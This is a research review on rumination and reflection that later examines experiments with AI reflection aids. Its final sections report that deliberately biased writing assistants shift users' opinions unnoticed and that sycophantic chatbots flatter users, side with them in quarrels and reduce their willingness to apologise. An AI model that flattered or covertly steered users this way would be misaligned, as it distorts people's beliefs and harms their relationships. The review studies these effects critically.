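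As with the choices between cars, the gap between the groups could come from either activity. Distraction seems to help. According to the review *Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms*, a few studies found that it improved mood more than sitting quietly or getting no instructions. Rumination also seems to have an effect. In *The effects of rumination on mood and intrusive memories*, an experiment with about 100 people, those who ruminated after a distressing film were sadder than those who did a control task. Average sadness fell across the whole sample, so rumination may have slowed people's recovery rather than made them sadder.

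It isn't clear why people have to be low already for rumination to hurt them. Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) describe two possibilities. Dysphoric people may have more negative associations with themselves, which any prompt about the self brings to mind, or they may simply be sad when they arrive at the laboratory. Ciesla and Roberts (2007) found some support for the first explanation, on which rumination amplifies the beliefs people already hold. They made people sad before asking them to ruminate or distract themselves, and rumination was more strongly linked to low mood among those with more negative beliefs.

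Studies that follow people for months or years generally agree with the experiments, with one important exception. The theory was about how long depression lasts, but the review *Rethinking Rumination* (2008) concludes that rumination predicts who will become depressed more consistently than how long the depression will last. These studies also can't rule out that something else makes people both ruminate and become depressed. The experiments can rule this out, but nearly all of them used students, and researchers can't check what people told to ruminate are thinking about.

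### Brooding and pondering

Researchers usually measure the habit of ruminating with a 22-item questionnaire. Some items, such as thinking about how sad one feels, are almost the same as items on depression questionnaires, so scores on the two would correlate even if rumination had no effect on depression. Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003), in *Rumination Reconsidered*, removed 12 such items and found that the other ten formed two groups of five. One group measures brooding, with thoughts such as "Why can't I handle things better?" The other measures pondering, which they also call reflection, and includes going somewhere alone to think about one's feelings, and writing down one's thoughts and analyzing them.

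The data come from interviews with 1,130 adults in California, who answered the questions twice, a year apart. The table shows how strongly each habit at the first interview correlated with depression.

| | Depression at the same interview | Depression a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Brooding | .44 | .37 |
| Pondering | .12 | .08 |

Once Treynor and her colleagues adjusted for how depressed people had been at the start, those who brooded more were slightly more depressed a year later, and those who pondered more were very slightly less depressed. The researchers suggest that pondering may feel bad at first but eventually help people solve their problems.

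The evidence that brooding goes with depression is much firmer than the evidence that pondering helps. Pondering predicts less depression later only after the adjustment, and a person one standard deviation above average in pondering would then be only about 0.06 standard deviations less depressed. The brooding items are also gloomier than the pondering items. Someone who often thinks "What am I doing to deserve this?" already believes that life is treating them unfairly, so the questionnaire may be measuring what people believe as much as how they think. Depression at the first interview also predicted more brooding and more pondering at the second, so low mood probably causes some of both.

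### Asking why and asking how

Edward Watkins, a clinical psychologist, proposed that the harm comes from thinking abstractly. Abstract thinking is about why something happened and what it means, while concrete thinking is about how it happened, step by step, and what to do next. In an experiment he published with Michelle Moulds in 2005, depressed patients thought about themselves in one of these two ways and then tried to solve interpersonal problems. Those who had thought concretely came up with better solutions than those who had thought abstractly.

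The difference could arise, for example, when a woman's friend seems to be avoiding her and has stopped answering her messages. A relative, a therapist or a chatbot used for emotional support could ask her either set of questions.

| Abstract question | Her answer | Concrete question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this keep happening to you? | I'm bad at keeping friends. | When did she stop answering? | The week after her birthday. |
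| What do you think it means? | People get tired of me. | What happened that week? | I missed her dinner and sent a short excuse. |
| Where will it lead? | I'll end up alone. | What could you do first? | Call her tonight and apologize. |

The abstract answers may be false, but she can't easily check them, and none of them gives her anything to do that evening. They also come easily to someone who already feels low. The concrete questions lead her to a missed dinner, which she can do something about, but they could also mislead her. If five friends have dropped her in a year, she probably needs to ask what those friendships had in common, and apologizing for one dinner won't help her find out.

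Abstract thinking isn't always bad for mood, either. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022), a pair of meta-analyses, found that thinking more abstractly slightly weakened basic emotions (effect size 0.2) and had no reliable effect on more complex ones. Watkins's finding may therefore apply mainly to people who are depressed and thinking about themselves.

### Writing about the worst day and the best

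If private thinking about a bad experience tends to be repetitive, writing might help organize it. Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Writing, Talking, and Thinking*, asked students to spend 15 minutes a day for three days on the worst experience of their lives. Some wrote about it, some talked into a tape recorder and some only thought about it. In a second study, other students did the same with their happiest experience. The table shows the students' life satisfaction four weeks later, on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for their initial satisfaction. Both studies used the same comparison group of 36 students who did no task.

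| | Worst experience | Happiest experience |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about it | 4.81 | 4.33 |
| Talked about it | 4.76 | 3.86 |
| Thought about it | 4.25 | 4.97 |
| Did no task | 4.67 | 4.67 |

Students who wrote or talked about their worst experience ended up more satisfied and reported better health than those who thought about it. Students who only thought about their happiest experience ended up more satisfied than those who wrote or talked about it, though they were no healthier.

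Students who wrote about a bad experience were hardly more satisfied with their lives than students who did no task, although they reported fewer physical symptoms such as backaches and colds. Thinking privately about a bad experience seems to have lowered satisfaction by more than writing raised it, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With an ordinary test, the difference between the students who thought privately and those who did no task has a p-value of about .08. Each of the groups that wrote, talked or thought about a bad experience had only about 20 people.

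If the harm is real, it is slightly at odds with the standard experiment, because Lyubomirsky and her colleagues had excluded students with high depression scores. But thinking about the worst thing that ever happened to you is more upsetting than thinking about how active you feel, and may be enough to make most people sad.

A third study, with 112 students, tested whether analyzing a happy memory spoils it. The students wrote or thought about one of their happiest days for eight minutes a day on three days. Half replayed it like a videotape, and half analyzed it step by step, asking why and how it had happened to them. Four weeks later, those who had analyzed the day in writing scored lower than the other three groups combined on measures of personal growth and self-acceptance, and reported more pain.

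The researchers think that explaining a happy event makes it seem ordinary, an idea from Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert. This resembles what happened when women wrote down their reasons for liking a Monet, except that here the event was over and nobody had to choose anything. But the researchers also asked students who analyzed the event what they could have done differently to change its course, which invites regret about a day that had gone well. The groups didn't differ in overall psychological well-being, and analyzing in writing was significantly worse on only five of 16 measures, again by one-sided tests. I would want a larger study before advising anyone to stop writing about good days.

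### Looking at oneself from a distance

Ethan Kross and Ozlem Ayduk think people can safely ask why they feel bad if they first mentally step back from the experience. They call this self-distancing. People can do it by picturing the event as an outside observer would, referring to themselves in the third person or imagining how they will see the event in the future (*Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*). The woman in the example might ask "Why is Anna upset about her friend?" instead of "Why am I upset?"

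In *When asking "why" does not hurt* (2005), Kross, Ayduk and Mischel had people recall a time when someone had made them very angry. Some relived it through their own eyes, and others watched it from a distance. Within each group, some thought about what they had felt and others about why they had felt it. People who asked why from a distance were less angry than those who asked why while reliving the event. This conflicts with a simple rule that "why" questions do harm. From a distance, people may be more likely to consider what the other person was thinking, and so find a different explanation instead of repeating the old one.

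Later research suggests that the benefit is real but small. *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults* (Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 25 experiments in which 2,397 people reflected on something stressful that had happened to them. The average effect was 0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.33. With an effect that size, the average person who reflected from a distanced perspective would be better off than about 58 percent of those who didn't. Murdoch and colleagues had doubts about the quality of the experiments, so even this estimate may be too high.

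Individual tests of self-distancing have had mixed results. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, an experiment on everyday negative events with about 380 people, self-distancing did not reduce people's emotional reactions. Looking for something good in the event improved their mood during the task by about half a standard deviation, so what people think about may matter more than the viewpoint they take. Research on memory is more favourable to self-distancing. A meta-analysis by Kucuktas and St. Jacques (2024) finds that memories become less emotional when people switch from seeing them through their own eyes to seeing them as an observer, but not when they switch the other way.

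Making a memory less emotional isn't always desirable. Someone who feels guilty about missing a friend's birthday may need the guilt to make them call.

### Therapy aimed at rumination

If rumination helps to keep people depressed, teaching them to stop should help them recover. Watkins and his colleagues developed a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which patients learn to notice when they are ruminating and switch to concrete thinking or an activity. In a 2011 trial, they randomly assigned 42 people who were still depressed despite taking medication either to continue their usual treatment alone or to add up to 12 sessions of this therapy. Those who had the therapy improved more and ruminated less, and the reduced rumination statistically accounted for part of the benefit. However, the trial didn't compare this therapy with another, so some of the improvement may have come from regular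 meetings with a therapist.

A Danish trial by Hvenegaard and colleagues (2020) assigned 131 patients to either group therapy aimed at rumination or standard group cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients in the rumination-focused therapy had fewer symptoms at the end of treatment (effect size 0.38), but there was no clear difference six months later. The two groups also didn't differ in how much they ruminated, although the new therapy was meant to change that. The treatment seems worthwhile, but the trial gives little support to the idea that it works by reducing rumination.

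### From mood to preferences

Most of this research measures mood, symptoms or the quality of solutions, and provides little evidence about whether people come to want the wrong things, but a few findings do concern preferences. In a 1993 experiment, Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema had students ruminate or distract themselves, then asked them about pleasant activities. Dysphoric students who had ruminated recognized that the activities would lift their mood, but were less willing to do them. In the 1999 research, dysphoric students who had ruminated also thought of good solutions to their own problems, such as studying harder, but were less likely to say they would carry them out.

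People who ruminate also tend to doubt their own plans. In *Can't Quite Commit*, Ward, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2003) had 70 students propose a new housing system for their university. Half were from the top 10 percent for rumination and half from the bottom 10 percent. The ruminators were less satisfied with their proposals, less confident in them and less willing to commit to them. A second study, on changing the curriculum, had similar results. But the researchers compared people with different habits instead of assigning anyone to ruminate. The students also had almost no time to prepare their housing plans, so the ruminators may have judged theirs more accurately than the other students did.

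The most likely link between mood and preferences is that people often form a preference from whatever comes to mind. Suppose someone who has spent the evening brooding is invited to a weekend by the sea. They remember their last trip, when it rained and they quarrelled with a friend, but not the one before, which they loved. Dysphoric students who ruminated recalled more bad events and expected fewer good things to happen to them. If the person declines and later feels better, they may wish they had accepted, much as the women with the cat posters may have wished for the Monet.

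To test this, researchers could have people in a low mood choose between activities after either ruminating or distracting themselves, then ask how much they enjoyed what they chose once they had done it. The closest evidence so far is about when people distract themselves. The University of Maine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* describes an experiment with 51 people. Those who distracted themselves straight after a sad film were better at solving problems later, whether or not they ruminated in between. Lyubomirsky and Tkach likewise recommend lifting one's mood first and tackling the problem afterwards. The same order might suit the person with the invitation, who could go for a run before answering it.

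## Experiments with AI systems that prompt people to reflect

People can now talk to a chatbot when they can't decide whether to accept an invitation or what to think of a new law. Some researchers have built chatbots as reflection aids, a term for any questionnaire, procedure or AI system that prompts people to think about what they want or believe. Unlike a blank page, a chatbot can respond to a vague answer with a question, but it can also give people ideas that aren't their own. Researchers have run experiments on both possibilities, but have seldom measured whether people end up with better preferences or choices.

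### Seven minutes with a neutral questioner

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and MIT, reports one of the most direct tests, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short neutral text about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their support on a seven-point scale, then spent seven minutes on a randomly assigned task.

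Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and reply in two or three sentences. It helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. If they wanted facts, it suggested they look them up. Others answered much the same questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text message in groups with others who had done the same task.

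The researchers scored the discussions on an index of behaviors such as justifying one's position, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that had written answers (d = 0.27). About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. Written reflection made no detectable difference to the discussion.

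The benefit appeared in the 303 groups that included both a supporter and an opponent of the policy, where the effect compared with the video was 0.38. In the other 88 groups, all three tasks led to similar discussions. This fits the argumentative theory of reasoning, since groups without disagreement have less to argue about.

Before the discussion, writing made people think they understood the policy less well than people who had watched the video (d = −0.20), as in the experiments by Fernbach and colleagues, but their views became slightly more extreme rather than more moderate (d = 0.14). The evidence for this shift is weak because the p-value was .041 and the analysis was exploratory. The researchers made 18 comparisons (three pairs of tasks on six survey measures), so chance alone would produce about one result below .05. Blumenau's larger, preregistered experiment found no such effect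 when people wrote down their reasons.

The table shows how much people's support for the policy changed.

| | Chatbot | Written answers | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change by the end, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

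Even among people who watched an unrelated video, 17.4 percent changed their rating, so some of the changes in every group must come from second thoughts about the text or careless use of the scale. The chatbot raised this share by about 13 percentage points. But people who had watched the video then changed their ratings more during the discussion, and by the end all three groups had moved about equally far from their initial ratings. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot led people to change their minds sooner but did not systematically steer them.

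The direction of change didn't differ between the groups either. This is better evidence than equal amounts of change, which aren't enough alone because two groups can move equally far in different directions.

Some of the early changes also seem to have been temporary. People who talked to the chatbot moved 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 points during it, for a total of 0.97, but they finished only 0.73 points from their original ratings. The other 0.24 points of movement cancelled out, compared with 0.15 for people who watched the video. Li and colleagues did not test whether these two figures differ reliably, but some people seem to have gone back on what they had concluded with the chatbot once they heard from other people.

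### What the discussion scores leave out

The same AI model, Google's Gemma 4, both questioned participants and scored the discussions. If people picked up phrases from the chatbot, the model might have rated their messages highly because they resembled its own writing. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of another Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement. The scores are therefore unlikely to be meaningless, but these checks could miss a modest bias towards the chatbot groups, and the effect is small enough that such a bias might explain it.

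People also score higher on the index for taking opposing arguments seriously, which the chatbot had just had them practise. That skill is useful, but a higher score doesn't mean they reached a better view. Nobody asked participants a month later whether they still held their opinions or were content with them, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot prevented the kind of regret people felt after choosing a cat poster.

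The chatbot was also unusual because Li and colleagues built it to ask questions. They caution that their results don't represent commercial assistants, which developers design to answer questions. Someone who asks a commercial assistant about facial recognition will probably get a list of arguments within seconds and may never have to think of their own.

### Goals, hints and emails

A chatbot's main advantage over a questionnaire may be that people feel accountable to it. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked 517 employed people to set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals. A second group first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their work, their priorities and what gave them energy. A third discussed the same topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon",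 a career coach the researchers built on Claude Sonnet, a commercial AI model. The results come from the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later.

| | Typed goals directly | Written questions | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks, as people rated it (1–7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| How specific the goals were (0–4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |

People who had talked to the coach reported more progress than those who had typed in their goals without support (d = 0.33), but not reliably more than those who had answered written questions (d = 0.08). They also felt more accountable for their progress than either of the other groups. This feeling statistically explained the coach's small advantage over the written questions, though that advantage could be due to chance. It didn't clearly explain the larger advantage over having no support. Most of the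 benefit may therefore have come from structured reflection, which the coach and the written questions both prompted.

Schimpf and colleagues also measured whether people were pursuing their goals because they valued them or because they felt they ought to. Neither the coach nor the written questions made any difference to this, although the questionnaire asked people to separate what they wanted from what they thought they should do. So there is no sign that reflection either distorted people's goals or brought those goals closer to their values. If anything, choosing well matters more when a coach makes people feel answerable, because that feeling will also keep them working towards a goal they would be better off dropping.

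Reflection may also make people less pleased with the help they get. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, studied students on an online programming course who could ask an AI system for hints. In the first of two trials, some students had to reflect before seeing a hint, some reflected afterwards and some did not reflect. Those who reflected beforehand wrote more about the problem, while those who reflected afterwards mostly commented on the hint. Students rated 54 percent of hints as helpful when they had reflected first and 61 percent when they had not reflected. With only 34 students, this gap could easily be due to chance.

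In the second trial, with 98 students, everyone who wanted a hint first got a prompt to reflect. One version only asked what the bug might be. The other also asked how the bug affected the program and how to fix it. Students who got the longer version suggested fixes more often, as the prompt had asked them to, and rated fewer hints as helpful (p = .017). They didn't solve the problems any sooner. The p-value is too low because the test treated all 381 ratings as independent, when they came from at most 64 students and one dissatisfied student could have given several low ratings.

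If the loss of satisfaction is real, it isn't necessarily harmful. A student who has already worked out the bug will find a hint about it useless, as one student complained. Unlike the women who regretted their choice of posters, these students were dissatisfied with a machine's advice.

An aid that asks people for their reasons also depends on those reasons being accurate. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI system draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, people wanted help mainly with emails that took effort. Urgency had no overall effect on their choices, yet people ranked it first when they were later asked to rank the four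 factors.

Lai and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a complete inversion. People ranked effort just behind urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, so they did know that effort mattered. Their only mistake may have been to think that urgency mattered too. Even this is uncertain, because people seemed to want help with urgent emails that were routine but not with urgent ones that were unfamiliar, and these preferences could cancel out in the average. However, the interaction was not statistically significant.

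Relying on people's stated rankings made predictions only slightly less accurate. A rule based on those rankings predicted 57.7 percent of choices, compared with 58.9 percent for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3 percent for one based on people's actual choices. Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge when people chose between homes, but they had 100 choices from each person, compared with only 15 for Lai and colleagues. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody knows whether these people would have used the help.

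People may not notice what their reflections lack. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 40 people write about a major decision, such as whether to have children or buy a house, to a chatbot that did little except encourage detail. Participants thought they had reflected more broadly and deeply than the researchers' coding of their answers showed. The study didn't test whether reflecting helped or hurt, but this finding matters for anyone designing an aid because Wilson and Dunn think that analyzing reasons misleads people only when they don't realize how incomplete their reasons are. A chatbot could tell people what they have left out, though this would also influence what they think about next.

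### Telling reflection from steering

People may change their minds after talking to an AI system because they thought about the subject or because the system steered them towards a particular conclusion. A system can steer people openly, by arguing, or less obviously, by deciding which considerations they see. If steering does the harm, the system needs to change. But if the harm comes from reflection itself, even a perfectly neutral questioner will cause it, and people should reflect less or in another way.

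One way to separate them is to give some people a system that favours a law, give others one that opposes it, and leave a third group alone. Suppose that average support for the law, on a scale from 1 to 7, turns out as follows:

- System in favour: 4.7
- System against: 4.1
- No system: 4.2

The midpoint of the first two groups is 4.4, so talking about the law with either system raised support by 0.2 points. The slant moved people another 0.3 points up or down. These estimates assume that the two slants have equally strong effects. Researchers would also need to check the spread of answers, because reflecting could move supporters and opponents further apart without changing the average.

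Li and colleagues' experiment mainly tests the effect of reflection because it used a neutral system, whereas most research on the dangers of AI conversation uses systems that researchers have deliberately slanted.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The clearest evidence of steering comes from writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence. In two preregistered experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's, according to the abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty, standardized tests and voting rights for people with felony convictions.

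Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased autocomplete shifted participants' opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and didn't notice that their views had changed. The researchers warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

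A list of ready-made arguments changed people's views less than the AI's suggestions did. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that people using the assistant in effect write the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. Naaman had described the experience similarly after an earlier version of the experiment, in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023): "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid."

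This resembles what happened when people explained political answers they had never given. But that can't fully explain the effect, because Particle.news reports that views also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Just reading a suggestion may bring a consideration to mind while someone is working out what to say.

Everyone in these experiments had to think about the issue, and the assistant's slant determined which way their views moved, so the harm doesn't come from reflecting. Because the researchers created the bias on purpose, the result shows that a biased assistant can shift people's views, but not how often ordinary assistants do.

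### Agreeable AI in a quarrel

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they flatter people and agree with them more than they should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common this was in 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o. The models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. The study also used a set of online posts about quarrels in which readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

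In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system over eight rounds of messages. Half talked to a system that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and half talked to one that disapproved. People in the first group rated themselves 1.04 points higher on a seven-point scale of how far they were in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

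In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, perhaps because people have fewer fixed opinions about a quarrel they have only read about. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received a disapproving reply admitted fault or apologized, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an agreeable one. The reply swayed people just as much whether they were told it came from a human or from an AI system.

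People nevertheless trusted the agreeable system more and were more inclined to use it again. If developers train models on such ratings, they may make the models even more agreeable. These ratings could be a problem even if they accurately reflect what people like, unlike the labels people gave after somebody had swapped their choices, where the problem was error.

Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI system with a disapproving one but had no group that thought about the conflict alone. The 1.04-point gap in people's certainty therefore combines any increase from the agreeable system with any decrease from the disapproving one. If the two effects were equal, each was about half a point. But the disapproving system may have accounted for nearly all of the gap, in which case people left alone would have been about as sure of themselves as those who used the agreeable system. The researchers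 had considered a neutral system but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with politics in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants stated their position on a topic such as gun control, and how sure they were of it, before being randomly assigned to a condition (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But Conlon and Schwardmann's review of the same research, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), notes that standard models, which had no instructions to agree, had no effect on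 people's political attitudes.

### An ordinary assistant compared with none

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing a sum with a stranger and predicting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, after talking to a standard AI model, or after talking to one instructed to be more agreeable.

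The standard model was biased towards what people already thought, offering about 16 arguments for a participant's leaning for every ten against it. Its chats still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 percent had expected the chats to drive these people further apart. The more agreeable model had a weaker effect in the same direction as the standard model, and it didn't push people significantly further apart than no chat did.

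The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser tells people things they didn't know. If users expect some flattery, they can discount it and keep the information. On questions with a right answer, the standard model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Decisions converged more when the model's responses contained more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments, but not when chats were longer or included more questions from the model. These correlations within the experiment aren't conclusive, but they suggest that people gained from the information and not from extra reflection.

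Convergence is less clearly good when a decision has no right answer. Suppose one person wants to give a stranger most of a sum of money and another wants to keep it all, and both end up near the middle after talking to the same model. Each may have learned something from the other side's arguments, or the model may have made two people with different values behave more alike. Participants became more confident that they had decided well, but that doesn't settle the question, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were confident too.

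The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has only that user's account and can add little. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies seldom mentioned the other person's perspective. When a user is deciding how to invest, the chatbot can supply many relevant facts the user doesn't know, and can correct a mistake even while flattering them.

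Their results on what users like are also compatible. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an agreeable system to one that disapproved of what they had done. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found a standard agreeable model more useful and enjoyable than an even more agreeable one. Users may want some support but notice when it becomes excessive. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the standard model was about as agreeable as the average of 102 others they tested, and they saw no sign that newer models were becoming more agreeable.

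### Long conversations about one's own troubles

Someone who feels low can keep asking a chatbot the questions that sustain rumination, and it will keep answering, whereas a friend would eventually change the subject. An agreeable chatbot might also accept a gloomy premise and sympathize instead of questioning it. But a chatbot could just as easily ask the kind of concrete questions that helped depressed patients in Watkins's experiment, which did not use chatbots.

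The closest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which compares an agreeable AI system with a neutral one that offers several perspectives. Two of its studies also include a system that challenges people's views. Over time, the agreeable system made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. This effect is distinct from rumination, but could worsen it if people stop seeing the friends who would distract them.

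Researchers could test the risk directly by randomly assigning people in a low mood to a chatbot that asks why they feel as they do, a chatbot that asks what happened and what they could do next, or an absorbing task with no chatbot. They would need to measure mood and whether people had acted on their problems, both that evening and some weeks later. If the first chatbot did more harm than the second when both were equally neutral, the cause would be the kind of reflection. If only agreeable versions did harm, the cause would be the way the chatbot steered people.

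Most evidence on reflection aids comes from a single session, so it matters to study them over weeks. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that people may learn to answer familiar prompts without thinking, much as they dismiss repeated warnings on a computer. They may also come to reflect only when a system prompts them. Prompts to think before accepting an AI system's advice are most helpful to people who already enjoy thinking hard. But if someone prone to brooding enjoys an aid's questions, that might be a reason to limit how often they use it.
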